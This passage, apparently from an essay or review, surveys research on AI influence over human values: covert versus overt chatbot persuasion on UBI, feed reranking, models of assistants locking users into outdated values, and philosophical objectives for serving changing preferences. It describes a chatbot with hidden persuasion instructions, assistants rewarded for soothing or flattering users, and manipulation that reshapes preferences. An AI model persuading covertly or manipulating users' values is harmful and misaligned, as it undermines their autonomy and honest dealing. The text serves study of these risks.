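Attitudes also moved most of the way back. Among people who returned 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the other 11, which could be politeness or a real change that wore off.

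### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers chose its subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

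One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 did too, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

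Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 moves them ahead of 51%. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. On the more concrete question of whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the overt conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, a change that could easily be due to chance.

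The overt result was 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's range, which is close to the roughly 13 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the British experiments. The effects were therefore similar once a persuasive conversation was under way, and the disagreement is over how much that tells us about ordinary use.

### Where the tenfold difference comes from

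The chatbot had few chances to mention UBI and did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the team added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered it.

Lack of exposure explains about a factor of two in the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert group's effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each person the argument reached. After this adjustment, the overt conversation was still about five times as effective.

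The covert message was also weaker. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt one. Someone who asks for help with a budget can also skip a passing remark about UBI, unlike someone whose task is to discuss it.

Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last heard about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on people the argument reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This result is only suggestive, because the team ran the analysis after seeing the data and recent openings were not randomly assigned. The team cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect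 did in Britain, about 0.05 would be left after several months, which is close to the covert effect.

More exposure didn't seem to make the persuasion more effective. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of people for whom they predicted the most mentions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the covert persuasion worked no better on the first group. This is weak evidence, because one extra conversation is a small difference and the overall effect was too small to compare reliably between groups. But it fits with *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), which reports that people's convictions stayed anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to arguments from AI.

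How far a covert AI persuader can shift opinion depends partly on the topic. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it can come up in any conversation about work or money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A covert persuader would have fewer chances to bring up immigration or abortion, and people would be harder to persuade on those subjects.

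Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though AI conversation costs almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

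Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. But without a control group, nobody would notice an effect as small as the covert one. The lack of visible effects is evidence against large effects but only weak evidence against small ones, which could still decide a close election.

Attention is less of an obstacle for Alice's assistant. She rarely discusses UBI, but she discusses dinner with it every evening. The field experiment shows how hard it is to slip in a subject the user didn't raise, but leaves open how much an assistant can influence someone on the subject they use it for.

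### Whether persuasion costs the persuader

Users noticed even the restrained version. On the team's five-point scales, people in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher for "trying to persuade" them and "feeling biased" (both by about 0.13 standard deviations or less). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it just as much during the study and trusted it no less.

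Velez and colleagues also took opening messages from covert conversations and had a model write replies to them under the overt instructions. A reward model scored the covert replies higher in 67% of cases, but the difference appeared only where the overt reply brought up UBI. Training on user feedback would therefore tend to discourage this kind of overt persuasion, which people dislike, but it can encourage flattery.

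These drawbacks may not stop a determined company. The team changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. In a British study of more than 42,000 people that Simon describes, giving models extra training in persuasion increased their effect more than making them larger did. Personalising the arguments made little difference.

### Arguing back

People may resist persuasion by an AI less than persuasion by a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

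Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they think is fixed. Arguing also makes people produce reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Alice has to remember why she likes morning runs if she defends them against Sam, but not if she just listens to an assistant praise evening runs.

Further experiments support this. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. These results are hard to explain if people simply trust a message more when it comes from an AI.

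Trust may still affect whether people listen. Stanford University (2025) describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. An assistant's restaurant recommendation may therefore be more likely to persuade Alice, both because she assumes the assistant has no stake in her choice and because she doesn't bother to argue.

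### Reordering social media feeds

A social media company chooses which posts users see, so it can introduce subjects they haven't raised. Researchers randomly changed some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that such changes strongly affected which political posts people saw and engaged with. But according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), seeing fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not make people's attitudes less polarised.

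Rankings that target hostile posts have had clearer effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* describes an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder feeds without the platform's help. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up the feed increased people's dislike of the opposing party, and moving them down reduced it. The results may differ from those of the 2020 experiments because those mostly changed whose posts people saw, while this one changed how much hostility they saw.

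*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers recruited 9,386 adult social media users between July and October 2024 and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. They designed four to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. They present the results as evidence that a platform can reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

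Attention seems to matter here too. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers encouraged young American adults to follow five video creators matched to their interests, and rewarded them for answering quizzes about the content. People who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved to the left on policy. As in the overt conversation about UBI, participants had a reason to pay attention to the message.

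### When everyone has an assistant

All these experiments compare individuals. If researchers change one person's feed or chatbot, most of that person's friends keep theirs unchanged and may counteract the effect. If a company changes everyone's, friends can reinforce the effect.

In the ramen equation from the discussion of social contagion, each person's view moves by a fraction b of any change in the group's average, so a direct effect on everyone is multiplied by 1 / (1 − b). If b were 0.5, the covert effect of 0.034 would double to 0.068. Experiments on scattered individuals can therefore underestimate the effect on a whole population.

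Tomašev and colleagues model such a population, with a personal assistant for every user. They represent a person's values as a list of numbers, and assume that some set of values would suit the person's circumstances best. At each step, the assistant updates its record of the person's values, and the person's values respond to several influences:

new record = old record + l × (person's values − old record)

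new values = old values + n × (neighbours' average − old values) + w × (values that suit the circumstances − old values) + a × (assistant's record − old values) + a small random change

Here l is how fast the assistant learns, n is the pull of neighbours, w is how fast the person learns from their circumstances, and a is the pull of the assistant. The neighbour term comes from the models of opinion dynamics described earlier. The assistant always pulls the person towards their past values, because its record is a running average of those values.

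### How far people fall behind

Suppose Alice's job is getting steadily busier, so that it would suit her to care a little more each week about quick meals. Let v be the speed of this change. We leave out the random changes and assume that her neighbours are in the same position, so they don't pull her either way.

After a while, her circumstances, her values and the assistant's record all move at speed v, with fixed gaps between them. Each week the record moves by l times the gap between it and Alice's values. For the record to keep up, that gap has to be v/l. The assistant therefore pulls Alice back by a × v/l each week. To move forward by v anyway, she has to learn enough from her circumstances to cover both:

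w × lag = v + a × v/l

Dividing by w gives

lag = v × (1 + a/l) / w

If Alice's circumstances change by v = 0.01 a week, and each week she closes a fraction w = 0.1 of the gap between her values and her circumstances, her values stay 0.1 behind without an assistant. Suppose an assistant pulls her values toward its record of them, closing a fraction a = 0.2 of the gap each week, while the record closes a fraction l = 0.05 of its gap to her current values. The record stays 0.2 behind her values, so the assistant pulls them back by 0.04 a week. To advance by 0.01 a week she has to learn 0.05, which she does only when her values are 0.5 behind her circumstances. Her values then suit her circumstances of 50 weeks ago, compared with 10 weeks ago without the assistant.

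Tomašev and colleagues obtain the same expression, v × (a + l) / (l × w). They also prove that, in their model, any increase in the assistant's pull makes people worse off when change is steady.

The assistant does less harm if it learns faster. The table varies l and keeps v, w and a the same. It also shows how likely Alice is to use the assistant, which in the model depends on how well its record matches her current values.

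| Assistant's learning rate | Alice's lag | Weeks behind | Gap between Alice and the record | Chance that she uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 10 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 210 | 1 | 0.7% |

With a learning rate of 0.05, Alice has little reason to be suspicious of the assistant. It agrees with her fairly well and she uses it most of the time, although both lag well behind her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that a flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because the user underestimates how outdated the record is.

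### Simulated populations

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants. Each person's values were 60 numbers, 40 for matters concerning the whole society and 20 for those concerning a local group. By default, a and l are both 0.1, so by the formula the assistant would double the lag behind a steady change. The stronger they made the assistant's pull, the less well people's values fitted their circumstances.

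They then tested sudden changes in circumstances. The stronger the assistant's pull, the longer people took to recover. Recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the learning rate below 0.1. In a run of 150 steps with an especially large change, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new circumstances and kept using their assistants.

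Under Tomašev and colleagues' equations, this is a long delay, although they describe it as lock-in, a state in which people remain stuck with earlier values. If circumstances change once and then stay the same, the record eventually catches up with the person, the pull disappears and the person adapts fully. With the numbers from Alice's example, closing 90% of the gap would take 22 weeks without an assistant and about 133 with one. In practice, the delay can still amount to lock-in if circumstances change again before people catch up.

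Neighbours can cause lasting harm when people's circumstances differ. Suppose values of +1 would suit Alice and −1 would suit Ben, and that each responds equally to the other and to their own circumstances. They settle at +⅓ and −⅓, which suits neither. The stronger the social pull, the closer both get to zero. Assistants that track each person don't affect where the two settle, since by then each record matches its user. But Tomašev and colleagues find that building one set of values into every assistant draws different groups together even when the social pull is weak.

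Society's circumstances also depend on people's values, because laws and institutions respond to them. Tomašev and colleagues add a pull, k, of the population's average values on the circumstances. Outside forces would then move circumstances at speed v, but the actual speed is

v / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + a/l))

With k at 0.05 and the other numbers as before, society changes at 67% of the outside speed without assistants and 29% with them. The assistants make people change more slowly, which in turn slows change in their institutions.

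### Whether the assumptions hold

Some of these results follow from how Tomašev and colleagues set up the model. The assistant has information only on what Alice used to value, not on her circumstances, so it can never help her adapt. A real assistant might point out that her new job leaves her no time to cook. If that reminder raised her learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the increase would fully cancel the effect of the assistant's pull in the example.

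In the model, the assistant's pull on Alice also doesn't depend on how much she uses it. In the last row of the table, she uses it less than 1% of the time, but it still leaves her 210 weeks behind. Real users who stopped using an assistant would escape most of its influence. Very outdated assistants are therefore less dangerous than the model implies, and slightly outdated ones are the greater worry.

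The size of the pull is the most important unknown, and the field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough estimate. If the chatbot argued for a position two standard deviations from each person's own, a shift of 0.034 in eight weeks is a pull of about 0.002 a week. If the assistant's weekly learning rate is 0.05, a/l is about 0.04 and the lag grows by only 4%. For the lag to grow fivefold, as in Alice's example, the learning rate would have to be about 0.0005, and the information in the record would be nearly 40 years old on average.

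But the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of conversations, while an assistant's outdated picture of Alice could affect every conversation she has with it. If influence grew in proportion to the number of mentions, the pull would be about 30 times as strong and the lag would more than double. The field experiment found no sign that more mentions had more effect, but it had little chance of detecting such a difference. The problem the model describes could therefore be serious or negligible, depending on whether small influences add up over many conversations.

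The comparison is inexact in other ways too. The chatbot argued against people's views, whereas the assistants in the model pull people towards views they once held, and people may resist that less. An assistant that orders dinner can also influence Alice without arguing. If it keeps ordering what she liked two years ago, she may never try the food that would have changed her taste. None of the persuasion experiments measured that kind of influence.

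The model also assumes that adapting to circumstances is always good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can drift in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker protection of human rights, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. This complicates their proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's pull and speed up its learning whenever the user falls behind. To know that Alice has fallen behind, the assistant must judge for itself which values would suit her, and it can no longer do that just by learning what she prefers.

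## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Alice tells her assistant to refuse her fast food for her health, but later cancels the instruction and orders a burger. Even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted originally and what she wants now, it still has to decide which preference to follow.

She may not have changed her mind. If the burger only appeals because it is close, as present bias predicts, she will want her old instruction back tomorrow, and refusing serves the values she had all along. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1980s that people who can't keep their own rules often look for somebody else to enforce them. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could do this, because it can commit to a plan that the person would abandon.

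A real and lasting change is harder to deal with. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the story, the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

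Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous because no strategy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. The designer therefore has to decide whose scores to use. As the examples of Bob and the conspiracy content showed, using the scores of Alice as she is at the time, or as she ends up, can reward the assistant for changing her. The alternatives use the scores of a version of Alice that the assistant can't change as easily.

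### The preferences she started with

The initial reward objective scores every step by the state of mind the person was in at the start:

sum from t = 0 to H − 1 of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The advantage of this approach is that Alice's later opinions don't affect the assistant's score, so her instruction about fast food still applies and the assistant gains nothing by soothing her or making her easier to please.

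The disadvantage is lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, this objective makes it show him conspiracy content for as long as it runs. If he later becomes sceptical, the best strategy under this objective is to convert him back, against his current wishes. Retraining may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in the same state of mind, he will report the same preferences when the designers ask him again.

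Lock-in can also happen when a system prevents a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which players come to enjoy whatever job they do. One player cares only about delivering plates of soup, but each onion she carries moves her tastes halfway towards carrying onions. A robot that serves her initial preferences would block her from picking up an onion, even when her carrying it would raise the team's score. A dinner assistant could do the same to Alice without her noticing, by never mentioning a restaurant that might change her taste.

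Serving someone's initial preferences can change them and make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing that ambition now, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

In the paper, Derek scores each step as an unhappy poet at −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. Over ten steps, the initial reward objective gives 100 for pushing him into poetry and 0 for leaving him alone, so the assistant pushes him and then keeps him writing. If each step counted as Derek judged it at the time, the same life would total −80, with 10 from the first step and −90 from the other nine.

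It isn't obvious that the assistant has wronged him, since he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. The assistant's behavior is harder to excuse in a second example. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so when he aims for two, he drinks one. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two, as he first wanted. This scores a perfect 0 by his original standard but −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still falling short.

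### Parfit on desires that someone no longer has

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. If Alice wants to go swimming tomorrow, she probably wants to go only if she still feels like it then. Her instruction about fast food is different, because she gave it specifically for times when she would no longer agree with it.

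Even so, few people think that a desire of this second kind still counts once the person has lost it. Someone who wanted to be a poet for years and then stopped wanting it seems to have no reason left to write poems. Parfit used such cases against the view that a rational person should care equally about every part of their life. That view implies that past desires should count as much as future ones, which almost nobody accepts.

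Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, begins with the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else. He compares this with being a person, which might be a matter of degree. If identity is also a matter of degree, a much-changed Alice forty years from now is in some ways like another person.

Derek Parfit gives the example of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. When he is older, he does beg her. She may feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that the older man can't release her from it.

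Alice's assistant is in the same position as the nobleman's wife, but the idea that later selves resemble other people can also count against the earlier self. If Alice in forty years is almost a stranger to Alice now, then Alice now has little more right than a stranger to choose the older Alice's dinner. The nobleman has a better case because his promise concerned land that would feed other families. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a modern case that falls between these two. Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, although he expects to prefer leaving the money to his children once he retires.

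### The preferences she would have had without the AI

Lock-in suggests letting the standard move as Alice would have moved on her own. The natural shifts objective does this:

sum from t = 0 to H − 1 of [sum over θ of P(θₜ = θ | the system does nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Each possible state of mind counts according to how likely Alice would have been to reach it by that time without the system. The simulated recommender with the penalty, described earlier, used a similar idea.

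Suppose that without the assistant, Alice would have a 70% chance of still avoiding fast food by now and a 30% chance of having relaxed. A burger scores −10 if she would still be avoiding fast food and +5 if she would have relaxed, and refusing scores 0 either way. Under the objective, the burger's expected score is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5, so the assistant refuses.

The assistant refuses even if Alice really has relaxed for reasons unrelated to it, because the formula averages over the lives she might have led, regardless of which one she is leading. A designer could improve the formula by updating the probabilities of those lives after events the assistant couldn't have caused, such as a good blood test. But the designer would have to know which events those are, and can't observe how Alice would have changed without an assistant.

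The objective doesn't protect Derek either. Left alone, he would keep his ambition and never act on it, so the objective gives all the weight to the preferences he has while ambitious, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

Preferences can also develop badly without AI influence. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often adapt their preferences to their options in this way without noticing, which he contrasted with deliberately learning to like what one can get. If the only restaurants near Alice's flat sell burgers, she may lose interest in other food, and the natural shifts objective would treat this narrower preference as her standard.

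Donald Bruckner disputed Elster's argument in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that adaptive preferences can deserve respect. Someone who develops a nut allergy and stops missing satay is better off than someone who keeps longing for it. So poor options alone don't discredit a preference. One way to learn more about a preference is to improve the options. If Alice can have good Georgian food any night and still orders burgers, the lack of alternatives no longer explains her choice.

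The most cautious objective would forbid that experiment. It maximises Alice's satisfaction at the time, but only among strategies that leave the development of her preferences exactly as it would have been:

maximise the real-time reward, subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | strategy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | the system does nothing)

A rule against changing people's preferences handles the cases of Bob and Derek, since the system leaves both alone. But it also rules out changes that people want. A language tutor would break the rule by giving a pupil a love of Russian novels, as would a therapy chatbot that helps somebody stop wanting to drink. A dinner assistant could hardly suggest a new dish, because the person might come to like it.

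### An idealised self

People routinely discount what somebody wants when drunk, exhausted or misinformed. The privileged reward objective extends this. It picks one state of mind, θ*, as the authority and scores everything by it:

sum from t = 0 to H − 1 of R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral judgements should be those of an ideal observer who knows all the facts and can vividly imagine them all. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. Nobody can consult these idealised people, so the designer has to guess what they would want and may assume that they would agree with the designer.

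Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can determine which self's preferences should count. In one of their examples, Diana, who uses a fitness app, has the same scores as Bob. When she is tired, she doesn't want the app to nudge her to exercise, but once she is exercising, she approves of it doing so. Many people would say the system should encourage Diana but leave Bob alone. Any rule based only on the scores and on how actions change states of mind must treat the two cases alike, so by that judgement it gets one of them wrong.

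One could reply that the description is incomplete. Bob's new enthusiasm, unlike Diana's, depends on false beliefs, so a model that tracked whether beliefs were true could distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help, but doubt that designers can gather everything relevant for a system that deals with every part of a person's life.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul argues that nobody can choose such a life in the ordinary way, by comparing how valuable each option would be for them, because beforehand they don't know and afterwards they judge by new values. This makes the fully informed Alice hard to imagine, since to know what each life is like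 she would have to become a parent and also remain childless into old age. Even if she had somehow done both, it's unclear whether she would still be a good judge for the Alice who has done neither.

Pettigrew and Paul have discussed this at length. One reply to Paul is to treat the unknown value as ordinary uncertainty. Alice can look at how similar people fared as parents and assign probabilities to how she would feel. An AI assistant with millions of users could supply unusually good statistics for this. Paul answers that someone who makes such a decision from data about other people is not choosing authentically, from their own point of view. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. That might suit Alice if she is deciding for herself, but it gives an assistant little guidance, since the assistant can hardly impose a discovery on her.

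### What all her possible selves would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. They call a strategy π unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the person could reach considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward, evaluated using θ. The system may use any strategy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass the test, meaning that no other passing strategy is better for one self without being worse for another. The test comes from game theory, where a deal has to leave each party at least as well off as it would be without the deal.

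Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career. Whichever career Taylor ends up in will seem the better choice to Taylor afterward, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule lets the AI encourage either career. It doesn't require comparing a cook's points with a teacher's, because each version of Taylor compares strategies only on its own scale.

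The rule is much less useful when the selves disagree about whether the AI should act at all. Over ten steps, the sceptical Bob gives inaction 100 points. If the system shows him conspiracy content even once, his score drops to 90 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes every strategy except inaction. The system therefore does nothing, even though the believing Bob gives inaction −1,000. He can't veto it because the rule only lets a self veto strategies it rates below inaction.

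The table shows what several objectives recommend in the examples so far.

| Whose scores count | Bob, who starts as a sceptic | Derek, who isn't writing | Diana, who is tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| The person without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| The person at the time, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
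| A privileged self | Depends on which self | Depends on which self | Depends on which self |
| Every possible self | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Kanwal and Tran object that the unanimity rule will often recommend inaction in practice, since inaction always passes. This prediction seems right, because an assistant for everyday life will rarely find an action that no possible self dislikes. The claim that inaction always passes is slightly too strong, though. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but in Taylor's case it isn't Pareto efficient, so the full rule excludes it.

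The rule gives a veto to every state of mind that the person could reach under at least one strategy, including strategies that nobody would want the system to use. The more ways there are to corrupt someone's preferences, the less the rule allows the system to do for them. For example, if a sufficiently manipulative assistant could convince Alice that vegetables are poisonous, then the Alice who believes this has a veto, so even a well-behaved assistant is not allowed to order her a salad.

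A related test from the debate about nudges requires approval from fewer of a person's selves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein later worried that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Pettigrew proposed a stronger test, which requires people's approval both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion fails this test, and so does Diana's nudge, since she objects while she is tired.

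### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew wrote his book partly because he had spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who have to reach a joint decision. His solution is to take a weighted average of their values:

value of an option = sum over selves of (weight of the self × how that self values the option)

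Suppose Alice's selves value tonight's options as follows.

| Self | Weight | Refuse the burger | Order the burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice when she gave the instruction | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Alice now | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Alice next year | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The burger wins narrowly. If we move a tenth of the total weight from the present Alice to the past Alice, refusing wins by 5.0 to 4.0. Nobody holds a veto, so the method nearly always gives an answer, but a small change in the weights can reverse it.

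Sometimes the choice also determines what the person's future selves will value. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer or to work in conservation. She values making her own decisions slightly less than conforming, and the conservation job suits her. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose she now values conservation at 8 and the police at 3, and would come to value the police at 9 if she joined. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same, so the weighted average across her present and future selves is 8 whatever the weights. If she chooses the police, the average is 3 × (1 − w) + 9 × w, where w is the weight of her future self. This exceeds 8 only if w is above about 0.83, so she should turn the police down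 unless she gives her future self more than five times the weight of her present self.

A person's past preferences may also count. Pettigrew discusses Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band. Friends finally invite her to join one, but she now wants to study particle physics. He considers the principle that people who benefit from someone's sacrifice should give some weight to that person's values, and applies it to a person's own earlier selves. If an earlier Blandine worked nights to pay for the education that now lets her study physics, her earlier love of music might still deserve a little weight.

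The method needs a common scale for the selves' values, which was already a problem for adding up Bob's scores. Carroll and colleagues raise two more objections. First, if a person sets new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead them to keep abandoning their plans. Second, it's unclear how to separate the weights from the values. The sceptical Bob's horror at becoming a believer already reflects how little he wants the believer's opinion to count, so giving the believer a low weight as well may count the same thing twice.

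Handing the method to an AI creates another problem. When Aneri decides about her own career, nobody else is choosing her future selves. But an assistant that tries to raise Alice's weighted average has an incentive to make her future selves easily pleased, because their satisfaction raises the average. Giving those selves less weight weakens this incentive, but it also gives less protection to the later Alice who will live with tonight's decisions.

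### How the change came about

All these methods are ways of choosing which self has authority. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* instead considers how the new preference arose, and requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. This rules out both talking Alice into burgers and locking her into salads. It also does not treat inaction as automatically safe.

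For Ammann, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on how it happens, whatever values result. One man is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only the second case seems wrong. Ammann suggests that the difference is how much people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. A third person comes to love jazz through weeks of recommended videos. Nobody coerced him, but he never set out to like jazz, and the recommendations, which serve a company's commercial interests, may have made it harder for him to change course. Ammann places this case somewhere between the other two.

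By this test, it matters why Alice relaxed about fast food. If she read about nutrition, talked to her doctor and decided that she had been too strict, her new preference should replace the old one. If her assistant wore down her worries because contented users give better ratings, the assistant shouldn't treat her new preference as permission. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy, so there is little established theory to draw on.

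The test has trouble with changes that people can't reverse partway through. Parents can't go back to being people who never had a child, and many of them are glad of how it changed them. A strict requirement that people can always turn back would count this change as illegitimate. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes, but thinks this is better than the alternative. The test also has trouble with childhood, because children have very little control over how they form their first values. Ammann regards the account as provisional and plans to test it on parenting and education.

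Alice gave her instruction freely, so it passes the test of self-direction. But she gave it to make it harder for herself to change course, so enforcing it seems to fail the same test. We can't use self-direction to decide whether to enforce the instruction until we decide whether the Alice who gave it or the Alice who is hungry should direct.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran also think researchers have spent too much effort on which values should count and too little on how values form. They accept that AI systems will influence people, and their proposal, Constructive Alignment, sets limits on how. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, similarly argue that preferences emerge through interaction, and that alignment has to involve more than satisfying them.

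A system that follows Constructive Alignment tries to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- The person should not reject what happened when they look back on it.
- The person's preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
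- The person's factual errors should not grow, where those errors affect what they want.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

We can test these limits on the assistant that soothed Alice's worries. She now feels no conflict between her values and her dinner, because the assistant removed the value that caused it. She also approves when she looks back. So the assistant satisfies the first two limits, and the others have to rule it out.

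Looking back is an unreliable test for other reasons too. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she can't wish she had waited, so her later approval wouldn't show that she chose well. Cheragh, by contrast, will regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. An assistant strictly forbidden to bring about any outcome she would regret would have no permissible option.

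The third limit is the most precise. It compares the person's expected preferences at time t under the system's strategy, π, with those under the baseline, π₀:

gap at time t = distance between (average θₜ under π) and (average θₜ under π₀)

The sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget, B, and each gap must stay below a maximum, δ. Kanwal and Tran intend the budget to limit total change and the maximum to limit its speed.

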